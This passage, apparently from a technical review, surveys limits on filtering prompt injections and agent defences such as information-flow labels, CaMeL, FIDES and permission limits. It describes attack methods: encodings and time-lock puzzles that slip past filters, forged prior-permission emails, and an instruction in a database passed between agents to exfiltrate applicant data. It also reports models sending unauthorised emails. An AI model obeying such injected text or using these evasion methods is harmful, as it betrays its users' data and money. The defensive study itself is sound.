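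*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger test, with up to 800 attempts per task on AgentDojo. The attack succeeded on 78.8% of tasks against Meta-SecAlign, the training method behind SecAlign-70B, and on 8.8% against Chen and colleagues' own model, which they trained on injections refined over many rounds. Other adaptive attacks had succeeded against Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues report that their model matches the security of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5.

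These rates can't be compared directly with He and colleagues' results, because the tasks, models and attackers differ. But a success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who made 800 attempts would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once.

People can also get past the most advanced models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, trying to hijack each agent without the user noticing. They succeeded at least once against every model.

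A thief who emails one company would usually have less information than these attackers, because the thief can't see what the company's assistant did. But if the company uses a public model and a public detector, the thief can practise on private copies of both and send only the email that worked.

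## What theorems say about the limits of filtering

A filter here is any program that accepts or rejects an input before a model acts on it. When one filter fails a test, someone may still build a better one. A theorem can rule out a whole class of filters, including ones nobody has built yet, but only where its premises hold.

### Predicting what a program will do

Some inputs contain programs, such as code in a skill file or a script that a user pastes in and asks the assistant to run. The filter then has to determine what the program will do. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies H. G. Rice's 1953 theorem to this task.

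Rice's theorem is about properties of a program's behavior, such as whether it deletes the company's files, rather than properties of its text. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem states that every non-trivial behavioral property is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it.

To see why, suppose someone has built a perfect filter, which always finishes and always labels correctly whether a program deletes the files. The filter is itself a program, so another program, Q, can contain a copy of it. Q does the following:

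1. It runs the filter on Q's own text. (Programs can reproduce their own text, by another standard result.)
2. If the label is "harmless", it deletes the files.
3. If the label is "harmful", it stops without doing anything.

A perfect filter cannot exist, because a program Q can always do the opposite of what the filter's label predicts, which makes either label wrong. The same argument works for any non-trivial property.

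Every real filter for program text must therefore mislabel some program or run forever on it. Adding a special rule for Q creates a new filter, which a different program will defeat. But the theorem does not show how many such programs there are, and a filter could still be right about every program a company ever receives.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and input length. If a program's entire state fits into one kilobyte, it has at most 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so it must stop or return to an earlier state within that many steps. A filter could in principle run the program until one of these happens, but this is infeasible in practice because the maximum number of steps is a 2,467-digit number.

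A filter can block every harmful program despite Rice's theorem if it accepts only the programs it can prove harmless. It rejects the rest without having to decide whether each one is harmful. The theorem implies only that such a filter also rejects some harmless programs. O'Connor's message language CBCL takes this approach by refusing every definition that refers to itself, even though some of them might be harmless.

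Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which the model accepts only inputs that its provider has approved in advance. The model then works like a large lookup table. The provider could in theory check every possible exchange, but there may be too many to check in practice, and the model loses most of its usefulness.

Rejecting the undecided cases is a good policy for code, since most suppliers have no reason to send such cases, but a poor one for ordinary emails, because a company can hardly ever prove that acting on an email is harmless.

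### Outputs that only the reader can decode

Glukhov and colleagues' second theorem concerns a model's outputs and does not assume unlimited memory. It assumes that the model can encode its answer in any way the user describes, and that the user may know how to decode the answer when the filter does not. It also requires the filter to treat encoded forbidden text as forbidden.

For any sentence that the filter permits, such as "The meeting is at 3pm", some code turns a forbidden text into exactly that sentence, and the user may know the code. The filter therefore has to forbid the sentence and, by the same argument, every other sentence, so the only consistent policies are to permit everything or nothing.

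The requirement on the filter is very strict. Few people would call a sentence about a meeting dangerous just because someone could have agreed on a secret meaning for it. The argument is also weak when a known program reads the output. A bank's software reads a payment instruction in only one way, so a filter on payments does not have to account for secret codes.

### A claim based on Gödel's theorem

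In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unproved.

The unprovable statements in Vassilev's proof have the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Suppose a checker could prove such a statement for a very large n. A short program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and output the x in it. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, so this program would be shorter than n bits, which contradicts the proved statement.

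The proof limits what a checker can establish about a prompt's shortest description, not what a filter can establish about harm. A filter can block a request for bomb-making instructions without knowing the shortest program that prints that request. The proof also uses a search that goes through the forbidden prompts in order of length. A program that can do this could recognise any forbidden prompt, so it would already be a perfect filter.

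Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow, because a filter that blocked every prompt would stop them all, although it would be useless. NIST advises developers to keep looking for new attacks, update their guardrails, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice doesn't depend on the proof, and the experiments with adaptive attackers are better evidence for it than the theorem.

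### Filters that compute less than the model

A filter usually has to use much less compute than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can make some harmful prompts undetectable. They published a peer-reviewed version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, in 2026.

The filter reads a prompt and accepts or rejects it. Its developers may send the model any number of test prompts while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's internals when in use. It must accept nearly all benign prompts, so it cannot simply block everything. The benign prompts must also vary widely, as ordinary correspondence does.

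The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computing. The sender can make the puzzle quickly.

Their puzzle uses repeated squaring. Suppose the sender multiplies the secret primes 7 and 11 to get 77, and asks for the result of squaring the number 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time. Someone who knows only the 77 works through the steps:

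2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16

Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The sender knows the primes, so they can replace this exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16. With large primes and millions of squarings, this shortcut is still fast, but doing all the squarings is slow. Each squaring needs the result of the last one, so cryptographers believe that extra processors don't help much, but nobody has proved this.

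In outline, the proof of Ball and colleagues goes as follows:

1. The attacker locks a harmful instruction in a puzzle that takes *t* steps to solve.
2. To any program that runs for much less than *t* steps, the locked puzzle looks like random digits.
3. The attacker uses it to produce a prompt that reads like an ordinary benign one. A filter that could tell the two kinds of prompt apart could also tell the puzzle from random digits, which contradicts step 2.
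4. The model runs for long enough to solve the puzzle, recovers the instruction and follows it.

A filter that accepts 99% of benign prompts must therefore also accept about 99% of these harmful ones, even if it is trained on better data.

Steps 2 and 4 depend on the difference in computing power. A filter that could run for *t* steps could solve the puzzle and read the instruction itself. The theorem covers filters that take at most about *t*ᵉ steps, where *e* is some number below 1. If *e* were one half, for example, filters limited to a thousand steps could not solve a puzzle that takes a million. Ball and colleagues consider such a difference realistic because a large filter would make every request slower and more expensive. They note that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models.

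Other theorems cover filters with more computing power than the model, if the model holds a secret key. In one version the attacker also has the key, and in another the attacker needs only a matching public key. Ordinary models have no such key, but a dishonest developer could build one in, much like a backdoor.

### How far "some models" reaches

The theorem shows that models exist for which prompt filtering fails. In a special mode, the model in the proof looks for a puzzle in every prompt, solves it and follows the result. In the first version of their paper, Ball and colleagues concede that their models behave in a "contrived and deliberately pathological manner".

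They reply that a regulator or another outside party may have to filter a model without seeing its weights. Such a party cannot rule out a hidden mode in the model, so its filter would have to work for every model. This is a strong argument against relying on an outside filter for a model from an untrusted developer. It matters less to a company worried about the thief's email, since the thief has no influence over how the developer built the assistant's model.

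However, deployed models can decode some disguised text when a prompt asks them to. According to Ball and colleagues, a follow-up attack by Fairoze and colleagues in 2025 got harmful answers from chat services made by Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral. Quanta Magazine (2025) quotes Fairoze as saying that the team "didn't really use any actual cryptography" and only took inspiration from it.

Ball and colleagues also tested two small filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get past a model's safeguards. They then disguised the prompts with five simple encodings.

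| Filter | Prompts that passed undisguised | Prompts that passed with an encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 (8 billion parameters) | 34.4% | 66.2–88.1% |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion parameters) | 79.5% | 78.4–92.0% |

The encodings clearly helped prompts get past Llama Guard. But encoded text looks strange, and a filter could reject any text it cannot decode. The prompts in the theorem look like ordinary writing, so this would not stop them. The experiments show that a weaker form of the problem affects real systems, but they do not show that deployed models have undetectable prompts like those in the proof.

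The strongest reply to the theorem is to check the model's activations instead. Once the model has solved the puzzle, the instruction may be visible there to a probe. Ball and colleagues themselves conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals and computing resources comparable to the model's own.

A filter could also examine the model's output. Ball and colleagues prove that this can fail too, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. Their proof applies only where harm is very hard to recognise, and they give the example of a complex business plan that quietly recommends excluding certain clients. They grant that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to determine. For example, a program can easily detect that a payment goes to an account that is not on file, however well the prompt hid the reason for the payment.

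Some defences, called wrappers, rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of rejecting it. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a limit for wrappers that leave every safe prompt unchanged and are continuous, which means that nearly identical prompts get nearly identical rewrites. Suppose every prompt has a danger score, and scores below 0.5 are safe. The wrapper leaves prompts with scores of 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If these prompts come ever closer to one with a score of exactly 0.5, continuity forces the wrapper to leave that one unchanged too. Under further conditions, some prompts above the threshold also stay unsafe after rewriting. The theorem does not cover systems that can reject inputs, so it has little bearing on a company that can refuse requests.

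### Detecting small changes to an image

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting an adversarial example and classifying it correctly are closely related tasks. If detection were easier, as researchers have often hoped, a program that looks for cracked crates in delivery photographs could reject a manipulated photograph without working out what it really shows.

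The theorem assumes a way of measuring the distance between two inputs, such as the largest change to any pixel. It compares two kinds of program:

- A robust classifier gives the correct label to an original image and to every version of it within a certain distance.
- A robust detector gives the correct label to the original image. For every changed version within a certain distance, it either gives the correct label or rejects the image.

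If a robust detector works up to distance ε, one can use it to build a classifier that works up to distance ε/2. Suppose the detector handles changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, out of 255. The new classifier then handles changes of up to 4. It receives a photograph that an attacker has changed by at most 4 levels, and does this:

1. It runs the detector on the photograph. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it.
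2. If the detector rejects the photograph, the classifier searches all images within 4 levels of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

The search must succeed because the detector accepts the original photograph, which is within 4 levels of the input. Any image the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original. The detector is robust at that distance, so any image it accepts there is labeled correctly.

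Real detectors make errors on some photographs, but building a classifier from a detector does not add to those errors. If the detector is robust on 75% of photographs at distance ε, the classifier is robust on at least 75% at distance ε/2. Tramèr also proves that a robust classifier at distance ε/2 yields a robust detector at distance ε, although this detector may reject more unchanged photographs.

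The theorem doesn't account for computing time. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and a change of up to 4 levels allows 9 values for most of them. A complete search could involve 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this search for a neural network, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier.

The theorem provides a way to test whether a claim about a detector is plausible. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any researchers had built. One detector from 2019 supposedly had 75% robust accuracy against changes of size 2.9, on a scale that combines the changes to all pixels. By the theorem, this implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%.

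Most of those detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them. Detectors for text have failed in the same way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that an adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three prompt-injection detectors.

The theorem does not rule out a fast detector, even if every equally robust classifier is too slow to use. Tramèr responds that nobody yet knows how to use extra computation at inference time to make a classifier more robust, and that the main obstacle seems to be a lack of training data. This is a reasonable judgement about current methods, but it is not part of the proof.

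The result also depends on a suitable measure of distance. Like other proofs about small changes, it does not cover the supplier's new photograph of a cracked crate. In text, "We have changed banks" and "We have not changed banks" differ by one word, so two emails can be close by such a measure and still need different labels.

### Two situations that look the same

The thief's email contains no program, puzzle or altered pixels. The simplest theorem, from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, fits it best. They compare two states of the world that look identical to an agent, one in which an action is appropriate and one in which the same action serves an attacker.

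They divide what the agent observes in a state *w* into two parts:

O(w) = (z(w), u(w))

Here z(w) is the evidence the agent has verified, and u(w) is everything it has not verified. In the invoice case, z(w) includes the facts that the email came from the supplier's mailbox, the invoice matches an order and the account number passes its checksum. The claim that the supplier has changed banks is part of u(w).

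In the appropriate state, *w*⁺, the supplier has opened a new account and emails its number to the company. In the attack state, *w*⁻, the account belongs to the thief, who sends the same email from the same mailbox. The company cannot see who owns the account, so O(*w*⁺) = O(*w*⁻).

Now let *q* be the probability that the assistant pays after observing this email. Because its observations are identical, *q* must be the same in both states. In *w*⁻ the attack succeeds with probability *q*. In *w*⁺ the assistant blocks a legitimate payment with probability 1 − *q*. The sum of the two error probabilities is

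q + (1 − q) = 1

At least one of the two error rates must therefore be 50% or more. If the assistant follows a fixed rule, *q* is 0 or 1, so it makes one of the two errors every time.

The proof does not depend on how the assistant decides, so it covers a small classifier, a language model used as a judge, and a human clerk who sees only the email. In Kim and colleagues' notation, *w*⁻ is the counterexample that proves a gap between Φ(A) and R(A).

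The company can still choose which error it prefers. Suppose 1% of such emails are fraudulent, a theft costs 4,860 euros and blocking an honest request costs 20 euros in delay. Paying on every email then costs an average of 0.01 × 4,860 = 48.60 euros per email, while blocking every email costs only 0.99 × 20 = 19.80 euros. Deciding at random would cost something in between. If fewer than about 0.4% of the emails were fraudulent, paying would be cheaper. These figures are invented, but the choice depends on costs and frequencies that no detector can determine from the email.

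### What the telephone call changes

The company can escape the dilemma by calling the supplier's old telephone number, because the answer becomes part of z(w) and differs between the two states.

| | The supplier changed banks (*w*⁺) | A thief wrote the email (*w*⁻) |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant sees in the email | The same text, mailbox and account number | The same text, mailbox and account number |
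| Probability of payment without a call | *q* | *q* |
| Probability of an error without a call | 1 − *q* (blocks an honest request) | *q* (pays the thief) |
| Answer on the old telephone number | "Yes, that is our new account" | "No, we have not changed banks" |
| Decision after the call | Pay | Block |

The observations are no longer identical, so the theorem no longer applies to this pair. Paying after a yes and blocking after a no avoids both errors. If a call cost 5 euros of staff time and always got a correct answer, it would also be cheaper than paying or blocking based on the email alone.

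Calling the supplier does not remove every pair of indistinguishable states, because if the thief has also diverted the supplier's telephone, the answer will be yes in both states. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian add the corollary that if every available check leaves at least one such pair, every policy will face the same trade-off somewhere. Each further check still makes the attack harder, because the thief now has to control both a mailbox and a telephone.

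The best objection to the theorem is that such pairs may be rare. A real thief may use an unusual phrase or write at an odd hour, and a good detector could notice. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that a pair exists in every deployment, but they expect the problem to become more common as agents work with less supervision. The thief in the invoice case has read weeks of correspondence and could quite possibly imitate the supplier's style closely.

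Their experiments show how well an attacker can imitate a legitimate situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never replied to the original emails without the user's permission, but it sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of scenarios after an attacking model repeatedly revised them. The successful emails most often contained a forged earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission. The best emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

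Some of these failures were avoidable. An assistant that could search the user's sent mail would have found no such message, so it could have told the two states apart. The high success rate mainly shows that the models accepted a claim they could not verify.

### Matching the remedy to the limit

The results describe three obstacles: undecidability, the cost of computing and missing information. A remedy for one may do nothing about another.

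| Obstacle | Where it arises | What helps | What does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | Judging what arbitrary programs will do (Glukhov and colleagues) | Accepting only a restricted language, and rejecting what the filter cannot prove harmless | A faster computer |
| Cost of computing | Reading what a prompt hides from a weaker filter (Ball and colleagues) | A filter with as much computing power as the model, or access to the model's internals | More training data for a small outside filter |
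| Missing information | Telling a true claim from an identical false one (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian) | A fact from outside the input, such as the supplier's answer on the telephone | A larger or better-trained detector that reads the same input |

Tramèr's theorem concerns computing time, which is what separates its detectors from its classifiers. But more computing power alone would not give a developer a solution, since researchers don't know how to build a highly robust classifier even with a great deal of it. The limit in Glukhov and colleagues' theorem about outputs comes from the filter's lack of information about which codes the reader knows.

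A detector as large as the assistant's own model might catch instructions that a smaller one could not decode, but it still could not determine who owns the account in the thief's email. A company that buys a larger detector to solve the second problem can waste a lot of money. It has to confirm the account's owner with the supplier or, if it cannot reach the supplier, limit what the assistant may do without confirmation.

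## Limiting what an undetected input can do

A company can stop the thief's email from causing a loss without recognising the email as fraudulent. It only needs to know where each piece of data came from and what the assistant is about to do with it.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control means labelling data by origin or secrecy and blocking actions that would use it against a rule. Computer scientists developed the method for ordinary software in the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapt it to agents. It works in three steps:

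1. Software labels every value that enters the system. In the simplest scheme, T means trusted and U means untrusted.
2. When an operation combines several values, the result is trusted only if all of them were. In symbols, T ⊔ U = U.
3. Before the agent calls a tool that has consequences, such as a payment, the software checks the labels against a rule and either makes the call or blocks it.

A language model can mix anything it reads into anything it writes, so its output gets the combined label of everything in its prompt.

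In the invoice case, the labels might look like this:

| Value | Origin | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Request to pay this week's invoices | The clerk | T |
| Amount of the order | The company's own records | T |
| Text of the email | Someone outside the company | U |
| New account number | A model that read the email | U |

Suppose the company allows payments only to trusted account numbers. The new number is untrusted, so the software stops the payment, however convincing the email is. The payment stays blocked until an employee confirms the change with the supplier by telephone and relabels the number as trusted.

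The rule also applies to an honest supplier's new account number, so following it doesn't require telling an honest email from a fraudulent one.

In Kim and colleagues' notation, a better check on the email would add assertions to Φ(A). The rule against paying unconfirmed accounts instead removes requirements from R(A), because it lets the assistant process the email safely even when the claim about the new bank is false.

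Labels can also protect secrets. Each label lists the people who may read a value, and when values are combined, the new label keeps only the names that appear on every list. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The software blocks an email if any recipient is missing from the list. Such a rule could stop an assistant from sending the company's supplier list to a currency converter.

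### CaMeL

Labels alone make an agent much less useful. Once an ordinary agent has read an untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards is labelled untrusted, so the software blocks its later actions. When Costa and colleagues added such checks to an ordinary agent, the share of banking tasks it completed in the AgentDojo benchmark fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed using two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues combined this idea with labels in CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which they presented in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

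1. The planning model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted data. It writes a program in a restricted form of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the reading model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a name or a number.
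4. The interpreter stores the value in a variable, with labels for its sources and its permitted readers. The planning model never sees the value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that looks at the tool, its arguments and their labels. The function either allows the call or denies it with a reason.

For the clerk's request, the planning model might write a program like this:

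```python
order = next_approved_order()
email = find_invoice_email(order)
account = ask_reader("Which account should we pay?", email)
send_money(recipient=account, amount=order.amount)
```

If the email contains a hidden command to forward the supplier list, the reading model may return nonsense. But the program has no code that forwards anything, so the list is not sent.

If the email contains only a false account number, the program runs as planned, and without a policy it would pay the thief. The policy blocks the payment because the label on `account` shows that the number came from an email. CaMeL therefore needs the separate planning model to protect against instructions and the labels to protect against false data.

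Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before any of it runs. One of their sample rules is about payments:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path through the program". The rule is that whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from untrusted data. In the program above, the amount passes and the recipient fails. The checker returns the path that breaks the rule, which the planning model can use to repair the program, for instance by adding a step where an employee confirms the account. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when it reached the payment, after spending time and money on the earlier steps. The early check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

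### CaMeL compared with an undefended agent

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on agents built on five models. The attack program rewrote each injection up to six times, and its only feedback was whether the previous version had worked. Its injections succeeded in 52.4% of cases against an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini, and in 28.0% when the agent was protected by PIGuard, a detector that had stopped every attack with fixed wording.

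CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks when there was no attack. PIGuard and another filter cut task completion by a quarter to a half. Most of the five models were small and inexpensive. CaMeL's planning model has to write a correct program for data it cannot see, so its drop in completed tasks may be smaller with better models.

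Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, studied systems in which several agents work together. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when every agent ran CaMeL separately.

A weakness remains in how agents pass work to each other. In one experiment, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of the job applicants on Slack. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send the message. An attacker had placed an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent and the database agent kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary, including the instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it planned an extra email that sent the applicants' data to the attacker.

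One remedy is to send the request and the untrusted data separately, so that the receiving agent's planning model sees only the request. In tests, this reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%. It also reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly for the strongest models. The same weakness could affect a company whose invoice assistant passes payments to a separate payment agent.

These tests used CaMeL without any policies, so they measure how well it protects the plan. They don't show how often a policy would stop a false account number.

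### FIDES

CaMeL's planning model has to write its program in advance, which is difficult when the next step depends on an email's contents. FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets its planning model plan one step at a time. The model sees trusted tool results directly, but FIDES replaces untrusted ones with variable names, such as `#read_emails_0`, which the model can pass to other tools without seeing the results themselves.

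Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planning model queries an isolated reading model about whether the emails contain a request, and the software allows only "yes" or "no" as the answer. This one-bit answer is too small to hold a prompt injection, so a policy can let the planning model see it. If the answer is "yes", the reading model extracts the date and names into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker could still cause a false "yes" and get an unwanted meeting added to the calendar.

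The planning model may also read a variable's full contents. The conversation then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks most consequential actions from that point on.

Costa and colleagues attacked agents running on GPT-4o with injections that exploit knowledge of the agent's tools. They counted 152 successes against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and none with the checks switched on. An ordinary agent with policy checks also had none. The checks therefore provide the security, and the hidden variables let the agent complete more tasks despite the checks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

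| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES completed 50% of tasks and the ordinary agent with checks completed about 42%. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Many of the failures in banking were intentional, since those tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file.

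The figure of zero successful attacks depends on which fields were labeled untrusted. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company can't label fields this way because it has no list of future attacks. If it trusts a field that an outsider can write to, the policy check will let the outsider's text through.

### Six simpler designs

A small company may not need a system as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current models can give reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for narrower purposes, on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs:

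| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action it picks, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | The content of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which other software combines | The answer about the attacker's own document |
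| Two models | The planning model handles untrusted text only through variables | The value in a variable |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The values that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The action that the request set off |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give an example in which an agent looks for this month's invoices among a user's files and emails them to the accounts department. In a careless design, one malicious file could make the agent send other files to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model outputs "invoice" or "not an invoice" for each file, so a malicious file can affect only whether it is itself sent to the accounts department. They point out that an attacker could also get a file sent there by making a fake invoice.

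Map-reduce would not be enough for the company in the invoice case, because a fake invoice in the accounts department is a real danger. An action selector might suit the company better. The assistant could have three actions: pay the amount of the order to the account on file, pass the email to an employee, or do nothing. The thief's email could still influence which action the assistant picks, but none of them sends money to a new account.

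### What the designs guarantee

CaMeL and FIDES both guarantee that no tool call breaks the flow policy. CaMeL also fixes its plan in advance as a program, which guarantees that untrusted text cannot add an action to it. The text may still affect which branch of an "if" runs, but both branches were already in the program. FIDES doesn't fix its plan in advance, so it relies on the policy alone.

These guarantees hold only if the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools themselves are trustworthy, the labels are correct, and the policy expresses what the company wants. They do not protect against a poisoned tool description, because the planning model reads it as trusted text.

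Even when every assumption holds, an attacker can do several things:

- Falsify a summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the reading model to write an empty summary. The agent then sends the empty summary to the right person, as planned.
- Supply a wrong value that the policy permits. Costa and colleagues' tests used policies that did not check the arguments of tool calls. Under such a policy, a payment that the clerk had requested could go ahead with the thief's account number.
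- Learn a secret from the agent's choices. If an agent contacts a supplier only when the company's budget exceeds a certain amount, the supplier learns something about the budget from receiving any message at all.

A company can remove the danger of a wrong account number by requiring the number to come from a trusted source, but it can't do this for a summary of outside emails, because the summary is meant to report what outsiders wrote.

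### Tasks that depend on outside claims

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that strict separation blocks legitimate work. In their example, someone emails to request a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If a defence stops outside text from influencing the agent at all, the agent will ignore the approval even when it is real.

Ma and colleagues' results give this objection some support. They sorted user tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" leaves nothing open. "Pay the bill in this file" leaves the amount and the recipient open, and "do everything on my to-do list" leaves even the action open. Attacks with fixed wording against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the action was open, and in at most 63.9% for the other kinds of task.

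Three defences that restrict the agent's actions kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of task. But on many tasks with an open action, two of these defences allowed the agent only tools that read data. This protects the user's money but also prevents the agent from paying the legitimate bills on the to-do list.

Policies can answer much of the objection by letting the agent act on a claim once it has been verified. The agent could look up the refund in the department's approval system, and an employee could call the supplier about the new account. Researchers call the change of label from untrusted to trusted "endorsement". Verification works well for bank details because suppliers rarely change them and the company already has a telephone number for each supplier. It would be much harder for a complaints department, since almost every message contains new claims, and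 many of them have no independent source to check against.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses endorsement to reduce how often an agent requests the user's approval. Its agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES. If a user's ten-item to-do list arrives in an untrusted email, an agent that requests approval for every action needs ten approvals. Prudentia can request approval once to trust the email and then carry out all ten items. It also has the policies in advance, so it can avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily.

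With the model o4-mini, FIDES completed 75.7% of the AgentDojo tasks and needed 36.8 human decisions on those tasks, while Prudentia completed 73.2% and needed 19.2. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any human decision, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action.

Endorsing a whole email at once saves work but adds risk, because one mistaken endorsement covers everything in it. If the clerk endorses the thief's email because the invoice looks familiar, the new account number becomes trusted and every later check on it passes. For payments, it would be safer to endorse only the account number, and only after the telephone call.

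### Checks that are sometimes wrong

A policy may also rely on a program that makes mistakes, such as one that decides whether a message contains confidential information. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is risky to reduce each judgement to a yes or no.

In their example, a policy forbids an agent to send data outside if any message it depends on concerns a certain company. A classifier puts the probability at 0.45 for one message and 0.25 for another. With a threshold of 0.5 for each message, both pass and the data goes out. But if the two judgements are independent, the probability that at least one message concerns the company is

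1 − (0.55 × 0.75) ≈ 0.59

If they are not independent, it could be as high as 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. The researchers calculate such an upper limit for the agent's whole series of actions, without assuming independence, and block the next action if the limit is too high.

The error rates have to come from tests. For example, if a program that removes names from documents makes no mistakes in 300 trials, its true failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. But Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot cause the failures. That assumption is reasonable for a program that works on the company's own files, but poor for a detector that reads an attacker's email, because the attacker chooses the words.

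### Permission limits

A permission limit restricts what an agent can do, whatever data it has read. For instance, a payment tool might accept only accounts on file, or an assistant that summarises mail might have no payment tool. These limits are simpler than labels because nobody has to track where each value came from.

Progent, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the user's request to set limits on tool calls and updates those limits as the agent works. In Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 52.4% to 7.7% and never lowered the task completion rate by more than 7 percentage points. The remaining attacks show that an attacker can still cause any action within the limits.

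Limits also have to be narrow enough to block harmful actions. Capping each payment at 10,000 euros would still allow the thief's payment of 4,860 euros, but restricting the assistant to paying accounts on file would block it. This restriction only works if the assistant cannot change the accounts on file.

### How well people confirm

Many agents ask a person for approval before they act. For example, according to Kolluri and colleagues, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot in the editor Visual Studio Code can read data on its own but needs the user's approval for other tool calls.

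People who see many security prompts tend to get used to them and approve them without much thought. Kolluri and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue, citing studies from 2011 and 2016. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

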